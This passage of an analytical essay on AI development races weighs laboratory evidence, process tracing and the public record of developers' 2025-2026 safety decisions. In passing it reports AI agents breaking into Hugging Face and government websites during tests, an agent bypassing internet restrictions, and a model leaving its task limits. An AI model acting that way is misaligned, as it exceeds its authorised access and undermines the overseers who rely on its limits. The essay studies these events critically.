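Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that economists often apply laboratory results too freely. In their model, a person's utility has two parts:

utility = M(action, stakes, norms, scrutiny) + W(action, stakes).

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit. The moral cost grows when the action harms others more, when society disapproves of it more strongly, and when other people are watching. Participants know that a researcher is recording their choices, so they should seem more considerate in the laboratory than elsewhere.

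List found that sports-card dealers in the laboratory gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them, they did so only when buyers could verify the quality and might come back.

In *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, Falk and Heckman (2009) reply that a card show is just another particular setting. They write an outcome as Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), a function of everything that causes it. For a race, Y could be a developer's safety level, X₁ the closeness of its rival, and the other Xs the remaining causes, such as the stakes and the personalities involved. Any study, in the laboratory or outside it, measures the effect of X₁ with the other causes at particular levels. Applying the result where those levels differ requires a model of how they affect it.

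Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) report in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that the economist Colin Camerer considers external validity crucial for experiments meant to guide policy but irrelevant for those that investigate general principles. Levitt and List partly agree, accepting that external validity may not matter in a test of a general theory.

Kessler and Vesterlund think the two sides of the debate over whether lab results carry over mostly disagree about the size of effects, while most experiments aim only to establish their direction. The size carries over only under the strict condition that the cause being studied has a linear effect that doesn't depend on the other causes. For the direction to carry over, the outcome has to keep moving the same way as the cause increases, and the differences between the two settings must not reverse that direction.

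List (2026) has since defended lab experiments against economists who would abandon them, arguing in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* that laboratory and field experiments measure different things and that a research programme needs both. Al-Ubaydli and List had earlier concluded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that economists need more field experiments linking the two settings before they can say much about whether laboratory results generalise. Such experiments are hard to run for AI races because researchers can't randomly assign a company a closer rival.

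### Students, executives and politicians

Executives may play no closer to equilibrium than students do, even though they make strategic decisions for a living. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, a review by the economist Guillaume Fréchette found 13 studies that allow a comparison of professionals with students in standard laboratory games, and professionals were closer to economic theory in only one.

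The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, with ordinary people who had taken part in the same experiments. Of 162 comparisons from 26 studies, only 19 (12%) showed a significant difference between the groups' responses after correction for the number of tests. In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) removed 23 comparisons they considered unsuitable, such as placebo treatments, and combined similar ones, which raised the share with a significant difference to 23%.

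More seriously, they found that only 28 of the treatments significantly changed the public's responses, and only 30 significantly changed the elites'. Two groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither of them. The groups differed significantly in 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites. These percentages are probably inflated, because selecting treatments with large effects in one group also selects cases where that group's result was high by chance. Neither these figures nor the original 12% is a good estimate of how often elites really differ from the public.

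A comparison using the 2026 race experiment would have the same weakness. Since the higher risk barely changed what online participants did, a similar result from executives would be little evidence that the two groups are alike.

Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all the groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Race models similarly predict that developers will take more risks with safety when the race is close and enmity is high. But the politicians were not randomly assigned to their districts, so competitive districts may simply attract more ruthless candidates.

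Ernst Fehr and List found that Costa Rican chief executives were considerably more trusting and trustworthy than Costa Rican students in a game in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. If the heads of AI companies are similar, they may reach the safe equilibrium of an assurance game more easily than ordinary participants. However, Levitt and List point out that the executives may have been more sensitive to being watched, or may have found the sums too small to be worth acting selfishly for.

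The evidence on students is more reassuring. According to an American Economic Association summary, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv compared students' survey responses with those of other populations and concluded that campus laboratories are usually reliable for general insights into behaviour. Software engineering is the closest occupation to the work of AI developers' technical staff, and most controlled experiments in that field use students. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, notes that critics of this practice worry especially about students' lack of experience and proficiency. That lack matters more when participants write code than when they choose between Safe and Unsafe.

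### Playing for larger sums

If players maximise expected money, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change their best choices, so a race for £2 has the same equilibria as a race for £2 billion. Real people sometimes respond to the size of the stakes, but not consistently.

| Experiment | Change in stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing money with a stranger | $10 to $100 | Median share offered fell from 40% to 20% |
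| Sharing money with a stranger | $10 to $40 | No perceptible change |
| Accepting or rejecting an unequal split | 60 to 1,500 Slovak koruna (eight days' wages) | People accepted low offers more often |
| Repaying a generous wage with extra effort | Up to three months' income | People still repaid generosity |

Levitt and List describe the first three experiments, and Falk and Heckman describe the last. Together, the experiments suggest that larger sums can weaken people's concern for fairness without eliminating it. They provide little evidence about races because none of the games had a prize for coming first.

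Higher stakes do not necessarily make developers more reckless. In Levitt and List's model, raising the stakes increases both what a person can gain and the harm they may do to others. If the two grow in proportion, the person makes the same choice as before. The harm to others matters most when a disaster would be shared. The risk in the 2026 race experiment was private, so the moral cost of harming others probably had less influence on participants' choices.

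Larger prizes also do not reproduce the losses developers face. The worst setback in the 2026 race left a participant with only the fixed £2 payment. A developer could go bankrupt, and a serious accident could kill people who had no part in the race.

### From one person to an organisation

Participants in the 2026 race chose alone, usually within a few minutes and without advice. At a company, engineers, lawyers, safety staff, executives and directors may all influence a release date. Even if each of them behaved like a participant, the company's choice would still depend on how it combined their views.

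Suppose five executives decide independently and each has a 56% chance of favouring the Unsafe option, roughly the rate in the two higher-risk treatments.

| Who decides | Chance that the company chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|
| The chief executive alone | 56% |
| A majority of the five | 61% |
| All five must agree to Unsafe | 6% |
| Any one can go ahead with Unsafe | 98% |

Executives persuade one another and defer to whoever is in charge, so individual participants' choices can't give exact percentages for companies. The same people could make a reckless company or a very careful one, depending on who can approve a release and who can block it. Researchers could test this by having teams of five discuss each move, some under a majority rule and others under a veto rule, and comparing both with people playing alone.

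Organisations also select their members. Levitt and List suggest that people with a strong concern for others may avoid financial markets and hire agents without such scruples to trade for them. Investors might likewise appoint a chief executive who is more willing to take risks than they are. Selection could also make a developer more cautious, if people who worry about AI risks choose to work for developers that share their concern.

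A company's behavior may depend as much on what outsiders can see as on who works there. On a British fruit farm, workers' pay depended on their productivity relative to one another, so anyone who worked faster reduced the others' pay. Workers held back only when their colleagues could observe them, much as the card dealers showed restraint mainly when others could check. If companies behave similarly, they will first cut the precautions that outsiders cannot see, such as testing before internal use.

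Company decisions also take much longer than a 20-minute experiment. In one field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder only for the first few hours. After a pay cut, pilots at US airlines had more delays for about a week. If players in the 2026 race followed their rivals' Unsafe moves partly out of irritation, a similar reaction at a company might fade before it could change the company's testing schedule.

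### Changing the description or the rules

Participants sometimes respond to payoffs other than those the researcher pays. Levitt and List report that defection rates in a prisoner's dilemma varied widely depending on whether participants thought they were playing a "Community" game or a "Wall Street" game. The 2026 instructions described a "technological race", which may have encouraged people to race. Repeating the game with instructions that describe a "joint research project" would show how much the wording mattered.

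People also bring their own interpretations to a game. When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, Orma participants in Kenya saw that one game resembled the *harambee*, their collection for building a road or school, and gave generously. An executive who sees AI development as a contest between nations might interpret a race game very differently from one who sees AI development as a scientific project.

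People's behavior also depends on which options they have. Many people give a stranger part of $10 when they can, but they give little when they can also take up to $10 from the stranger. Race games usually let participants choose only between more and less safety, while a real developer can also merge with a rival, lobby for regulation, share its safety research or leave the race.

A laboratory result can reverse when people are free not to take part. In laboratory experiments, charity auctions in which everyone pays their bid, including the losers, raised more money than other ways of collecting donations. In field studies they raised less, because potential donors chose not to take part. An AI race resembles these auctions in that the losers don't get back what they spent. If developers can leave, the most careful ones may go first, and those who remain would then be more reckless as a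 group than the fixed set of players in a laboratory version.

The pace of an experiment can also reverse its result. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. Sellers earned less from these auctions than from sealed-bid auctions in laboratory experiments, but more in a field study. The laboratory clocks lowered the price by about 1% or 2% a second, compared with about 5% a day in the field. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica then showed that slowing the clock alone reversed the ranking in the laboratory.

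Kessler and Vesterlund attribute such reversals to experiments that left out an important feature of the setting, rather than to laboratory methods as such. They know of no evidence that the more widely debated differences between laboratory and field, such as scrutiny and small stakes, reverse the direction of an effect. This is a fair defence of laboratories, but a government that applies a finding to AI companies could still get the direction of an effect wrong, because it may not know what the experiment left out.

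### Asking AI company staff

Surveys of AI company staff could help with the premise about payoffs, which is the hardest to check in a laboratory because the experimenter chooses the payoffs. For example, a survey could measure enmity as *Racing to the precipice* defines it. Researchers would ask staff to choose between two outcomes:

- a rival certainly builds advanced AI safely;
- their own company tries, with a stated chance of success and otherwise a disaster.

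They would vary the stated chance until the respondent had no preference. A respondent who is indifferent at 70% values a rival's safe victory 70% as much as their own company's, so their enmity is 0.3. Indifference at 40% would mean an enmity of 0.6.

Respondents might want to appear responsible, or might fear that their employer would see their answers. Levitt and List describe a technique that hides individual answers. Adapted to AI companies, it would tell staff to answer "yes" if their company had ever shortened safety testing because of a rival, or if their mother was born in the first half of the year. A "yes" then reveals nothing certain about the company. If half of all mothers were born in those months, researchers can still estimate the true share:

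share reporting shortened tests = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1.

If 65% answer "yes", the estimate is 30%. But ten employees of one company may all be describing the same decision, so researchers should not count them as ten cases.

AI company staff could also play the race game itself. With 63 pairs of staff and 63 pairs from the general public, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 392 pairs from each group, and few companies have that many people who influence releases. Staff who volunteered might also be unrepresentative of their colleagues. The card dealers who refused to join List's laboratory experiment behaved less generously at the card show than those who agreed, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

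### What a result would count against

Kessler and Vesterlund argue that a factor with no effect under tight laboratory control is unlikely to have one in a more complicated setting. By this reasoning, the 2026 race counts against the general claim that people take much more care when their private risk rises from 60% to 90%. Developers might still respond, because they employ analysts and have months to decide, but that argument is specific to companies and needs evidence from them.

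A confirmed prediction shows less about developers, because participants who cut their safety level when a rival gets close are responding to payoffs set by the experimenter. Developers might face quite different payoffs, such as those in Tsoy's model, which has no race.

Some directional predictions are also more likely to carry over than others. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know. The effect of information is less dependable, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model it can reverse as decisiveness changes. We can therefore learn little about AI developers from an experiment on secrecy unless we know how decisive their race is. An experiment on extra resources has a similar problem, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that the effect of extra resources on danger depends on the number of firms.

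Results depend on the design even within the laboratory. List describes a 2023 project that tested whether competition affects moral behaviour by randomly assigning thousands of participants to experimental designs from different research teams. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9 times the sampling error alone. If the same ratio applied to the 2026 race experiment, the margin of error on the difference between the 60% and 90% treatments would grow from 6 or 7 percentage points to between 11 and 13.

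## Case studies of AI companies' decisions

Case studies examine decisions made under the payoffs that developers actually face, but researchers can't observe what a company would have decided without rivals. Process tracing lets them draw conclusions from a single case despite this. The researcher first writes down the competing explanations, then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Even dramatic evidence should not change the researcher's opinion if it is equally likely under all of them.

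### From a memo to a probability

Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to five. It may have feared that a rival would release first, or it may simply have been cutting costs. The researcher considers these explanations equally likely, at 0.5 each, and then finds a planning memo that sets the launch a week before a rival's expected release. All the numbers here are invented. The researcher puts the probability of finding such a memo at 0.6 if the company was racing and 0.2 if it was cutting costs. Bayes' rule then gives

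probability of race, given the memo = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If the researcher had searched the same files and found no memo, the probability of a race would have fallen to 0.33. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of evidence, starting from even odds each time.

| Evidence | Probability if racing | Probability if cutting costs | Race, if found | Race, if not found |
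|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planning memo | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Something a racing company almost always leaves behind | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Something only a racing company would write | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| A statement any company would make | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.43 after reading the memo. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the memo would take the researcher from 0.75 to 0.9, but a press release based on the memo would add nothing. The result also depends on which explanations the researcher lists. A third explanation might be that the company had promised a customer an earlier date. If that made the memo as likely as a race would, and all three explanations started out equally probable, the probability of a race after reading the memo would be 0.43.

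### Five explanations for three cases

Five explanations could account for the safety decisions that AI companies made public in 2025 and 2026. Two of them, a race model and a conditional strategy, come from the formal models. The other three are a common shock (an incident that alarms the whole industry), fear of regulation, and the wish for a good reputation before selling shares.

| Explanation | Safety rules that mention rivals | Pauses of summer 2026 | Pledges on outside evaluators |
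|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | Exceptions depend on the company's lead | Only a clear leader pauses | Companies take cheap steps alone and costly ones only together |
| Conditional strategy | Exceptions depend on rivals' conduct | A pause follows a rival's pause | A rival matches the pledge and then the practice |
| Common shock | Rules tighten after an incident | Companies pause at about the same time | Pledges follow an incident and come from every company |
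| Fear of regulation | Rules change as laws approach | Companies pause when officials threaten action | Companies offer what a law might demand |
| Reputation before a share sale | No unflattering changes near a sale | Companies publicise pauses and keep selling | Companies about to sell shares pledge most, and effort fades afterwards |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Anyone who derives the models' predictions now already knows what happened, and will be tempted to derive predictions that match it.

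### Rules with an exception for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its precautions against dangerous capabilities. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

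In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Both changes look like evidence of a race, but they fit different models. Anthropic's exception depends on its position in the race, which is close to the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader that is barely ahead would lose its lead if it were more than minimally cautious. OpenAI's exception is a conditional strategy because it depends on a rival's conduct. It is milder than the copying rule in Han and colleagues' model, because OpenAI promised to remain safer than the rival it was responding to.

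The timing of OpenAI's clause is weak evidence of why the company added it. It came three months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised its American competitors with its R1 model, but AI companies release products so often that a rival's release would almost certainly have come shortly before the clause, whatever OpenAI's reason.

A legal explanation fits the timing of Anthropic's change better. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. However, Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. If the law holds Anthropic to that framework rather than to its own policy, the company had less need to weaken the policy.

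The share-sale explanation is too flexible to test here. A company that wants to look careful would avoid dropping a famous safety pledge in the year it sells shares. But a pledge to halt development could also worry investors, which gives the company a reason to drop it before the sale. Unless a researcher decides beforehand which effect is stronger, either outcome will seem to confirm the explanation.

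Anthropic's conduct in the following months is better evidence than its wording. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by doing so. If so, Anthropic was delaying a powerful model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. This is surprising if it simply wanted to escape a burdensome promise, but expected of a leader far enough ahead to be cautious. However, the only evidence is Amodei's own account, given months later and shortly before the company sold shares. A shortage of computing power for serving customers could also have delayed the model.

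The two texts support the view that developers make safety depend on their rivals. They are weaker evidence that rivals have caused a developer to drop any particular precaution. OpenAI's clause will be the easier one to test, because the company promised to announce publicly any use of it.

### The pauses of summer 2026

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

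On September 20, another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. By the end of the month it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests.

The order of events favours the shock explanation. Each company paused after its own agents had broken into other people's systems, and OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, paused the most. A conditional strategy explains the pauses less well. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, but OpenAI paused training without waiting for them to do the same.

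It is less clear that the shock was common to the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic. Companies may therefore respond more to their own accidents than to a rival's. That would fit Han and colleagues' finding that a high private risk makes developers careful. A company whose agents break into another firm can expect lawsuits and lost customers. But a company can release finished models while slowing its work on the next ones, so Google's releases do not show how cautious its training was.

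Fear of the authorities is hard to separate from the incident, because the incident drew their attention. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit came too late to cause the summer pauses, although OpenAI may have expected something like it. New federal rules were a weaker threat. The Associated Press reports that President Donald Trump rejected the need for them and called talk of risks to humanity a hoax.

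The pauses were also useful publicity. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's pause in training as an example of companies acting on safety themselves. However, Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the company's share sale. If OpenAI were cautious only to help sell shares, it would have little reason to postpone the sale, unless it expected a low price after that summer's events.

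These pauses are evidence against a simple race model in which closely matched developers never slow down alone. They are consistent with a model in which a developer pauses briefly when the danger to itself becomes obvious. To estimate how much competition shortened the pauses, a researcher would need to know how long OpenAI would have waited without competitors.

### One pledge and a quick reply

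In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what groups of misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

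Evaluators take some of Anthropic's money and effort and reduce its secrecy, but they need not slow its training much. The steps that would slow Anthropic down depended on other companies and governments. A race model predicts this division. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage.

Altman soon agreed and said OpenAI would adopt evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI seems to have copied its rival's last move, as happened in the 2026 race experiment, except that here the move was a safe one. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, so OpenAI may already have been considering similar measures in response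 to the same break-in.

Martin describes the companies' view as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, however, they are in an assurance game. Altman's reply shows that he wanted to appear willing to match, but he would probably want that in either game.

Other companies' responses help distinguish between the explanations. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call but, according to Outlook India, said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said that Meta had delayed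 one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg's position is evidence against the idea that a shock persuaded every company to support a slowdown, though Meta's delay suggests that it had some concern about the risks. A race model can explain his reluctance, because a slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking is unattractive to a company that is behind. Musk's endorsement fits that model less well, unless he expected it to have little effect. The evidence for the share-sale explanation is also mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares and made the firmest pledges, while Meta was already listed and made none. But Hassabis supported the call even though Google's parent company was also listed.

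Critics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that large developers were using safety to shut out smaller competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, thought the talk would dissipate the political will for real action.

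Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. The dates support this, since Amodei argued for stronger rules in a June 2026 essay, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, citing the cybersecurity risks that Mythos had revealed. The break-in therefore cannot explain why Anthropic wanted regulation, though it may explain why Amodei began calling for a slowdown in September. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the days after the first essay, which weakens the view that the warnings were sales talk.

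*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "Race to the Top", in which developers compete by being responsible. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can increase safety investment, much as competition for customers can in Tsoy's model. He also admits that this approach works better for a leading company, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that its best practices are still inadequate.

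### Did the companies keep their pledges?

Anthropic moved first when it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings.

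| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six METR employees | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks; METR: two planned assessments |
| Access | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and systems, depending on the assessment |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
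| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic may redact | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* report the terms of METR's access at Anthropic. UA.News adds that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, and that evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

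Anthropic kept the main part of its pledge, but the public learned less than the announcement suggested it would. CNA described the permitted redactions as limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

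Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. We would expect a company in a race to give this reason, but a company that wanted to slow the industry down or hide bad news could give it too. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which makes hiding bad news harder. Rivalry may therefore limit outside checking even at a company that wants it.

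OpenAI's arrangements fell further short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise of such access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments had no established standards, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

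Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI instead cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies had signed this voluntary agreement on independent assessment on September 29, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

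The accord makes the case harder to interpret because, after September 29, OpenAI had a reason to set up an evaluator programme even if Anthropic had never made its pledge. Before then, such a programme would have been fairly good evidence that OpenAI was matching Anthropic. California's lawsuit is a less likely cause of the programme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated November 13, and ITPro places the lawsuit in the same week as its report on OpenAI's November 16 announcement, so OpenAI had probably negotiated at least the Transluce agreement before the state sued.

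OpenAI's choices about its evaluation programme would be unlikely if the programme were purely for show. A company interested only in appearances would choose friendly evaluators, but OpenAI chose Transluce, which had revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, had told the Associated Press that the companies wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose who graded them. OpenAI also let assessors discuss the limits on their work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the agreement.

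Evaluators' independence is still disputed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports concerns about their close ties to the industry, including shared investors and funders.

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within about a day, but two months later it was giving narrower access than Anthropic. A developer following a strict conditional strategy would have matched the access as well as the promise. The narrower access is consistent with a race model, in which secrets are valuable, and with a concern for reputation, since the public notices a pledge more readily than the rules on talking to staff. The accord may also have mattered. The evidence does not clearly favour any one of these three explanations.

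### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced a more expensive measure: Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from large amounts of data, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research on new models continued.

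Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If that means three months, six weeks is nearly half the gap. Amodei also said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. The decision does not fit a conditional strategy well, because Google was still releasing frontier models and Anthropic did not make its delay depend on a matching delay.

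Other parts of the announcement fit a race model better. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training ends before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait about 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary delay is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This preference for common rules fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

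The proposed law is poor evidence that Anthropic acted out of fear of regulation. Amodei asked for government powers to block both the training and the release of unsafe models. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. A company trying to escape regulation would probably have proposed weaker rules. Strict rules might still appeal to a company that wants to burden smaller competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes an AI start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who accused established developers of writing rules that would keep new competitors out of the market. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection for small start-ups but not for a company trying to catch up.

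Tech Trenches argues for the share-sale explanation. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and its prospectus had already disclosed the training delay as a risk to investors. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the same delay as safety leadership. Anthropic had also released two new models ten days before the listing, so customers saw no interruption. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

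The order of events does not clearly support the explanation that Anthropic wanted the delay to help sell its shares. For that purpose, it would have done better to publicise the delay before November 19 than to list it among the risks. A listed company still benefits from a good reputation, but that is a different motive from showing caution only until the shares are sold.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody else can confirm how long the delay is. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus and the essay both come from Anthropic, so they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence. METR could provide independent evidence if Anthropic let it publish the planned and actual dates.

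Critics also object to the size of the measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and that developers can build it safely.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay beyond January 2027 if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then, so researchers can write down predictions before the result is known. If pressure from rivals determines the date, training should start in January even if important work is unfinished, especially if a competitor has just moved ahead. Anthropic should be willing to miss January while a competitor advances if the safety work determines the date. Starting on time with all the work complete would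 fit both explanations. Outsiders can tell these outcomes apart only if Anthropic states its security and alignment goals in advance and an evaluator reports whether it met them.

### What the public record leaves out

Companies announce their pauses, but they have little reason to announce that they shortened a test. Suppose developers make 100 decisions about testing in a year. Because of competition, they quietly shorten 30 tests, and they publicly extend five. Someone who studied the public cases would find five examples of caution and none of racing. Public cases can also exaggerate racing, because journalists and former employees look for broken promises and seldom report on tests that went ahead as planned. Researchers would do better to choose cases by a fixed rule, such as taking every major release in a year, and ask the same questions about each one.

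The companies also wrote most of the available documents, including policies, essays and blog posts, for customers, officials, recruits and investors. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 shows that the company will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice. A researcher who reads only one may mistake the legal minimum for what the company plans to do, or mistake what it hopes to do for what it is obliged to do.

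Statements in favour of safety are easy to make, and a developer will say it takes risks seriously whether or not it is racing, so these statements resemble the last row of the table of invented probabilities. Statements deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. According to Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His sacrifice is good evidence that he believed this, but weaker evidence about why executives made any particular decision, since a researcher on a training team might not know their reasons.

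The best evidence would be internal planning documents, which lawsuits can force companies to hand over. If California's case against OpenAI reaches discovery, the state will probably look for messages in which managers put speed ahead of safety. A researcher would also need the messages in which they did not, because any large company is likely to have a few damaging emails, whether or not rivals determine how much it spends on safety.

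## Evidence from other industries and earlier technology races

AI companies have made only a handful of safety decisions in public, compared with many thousands by biologists, garages and airlines. Economists have measured how the quality of work in those three fields changes with competition or financial pressure.

### Racing to solve a protein

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores measure how well a team did the work, regardless of how interesting the protein is.

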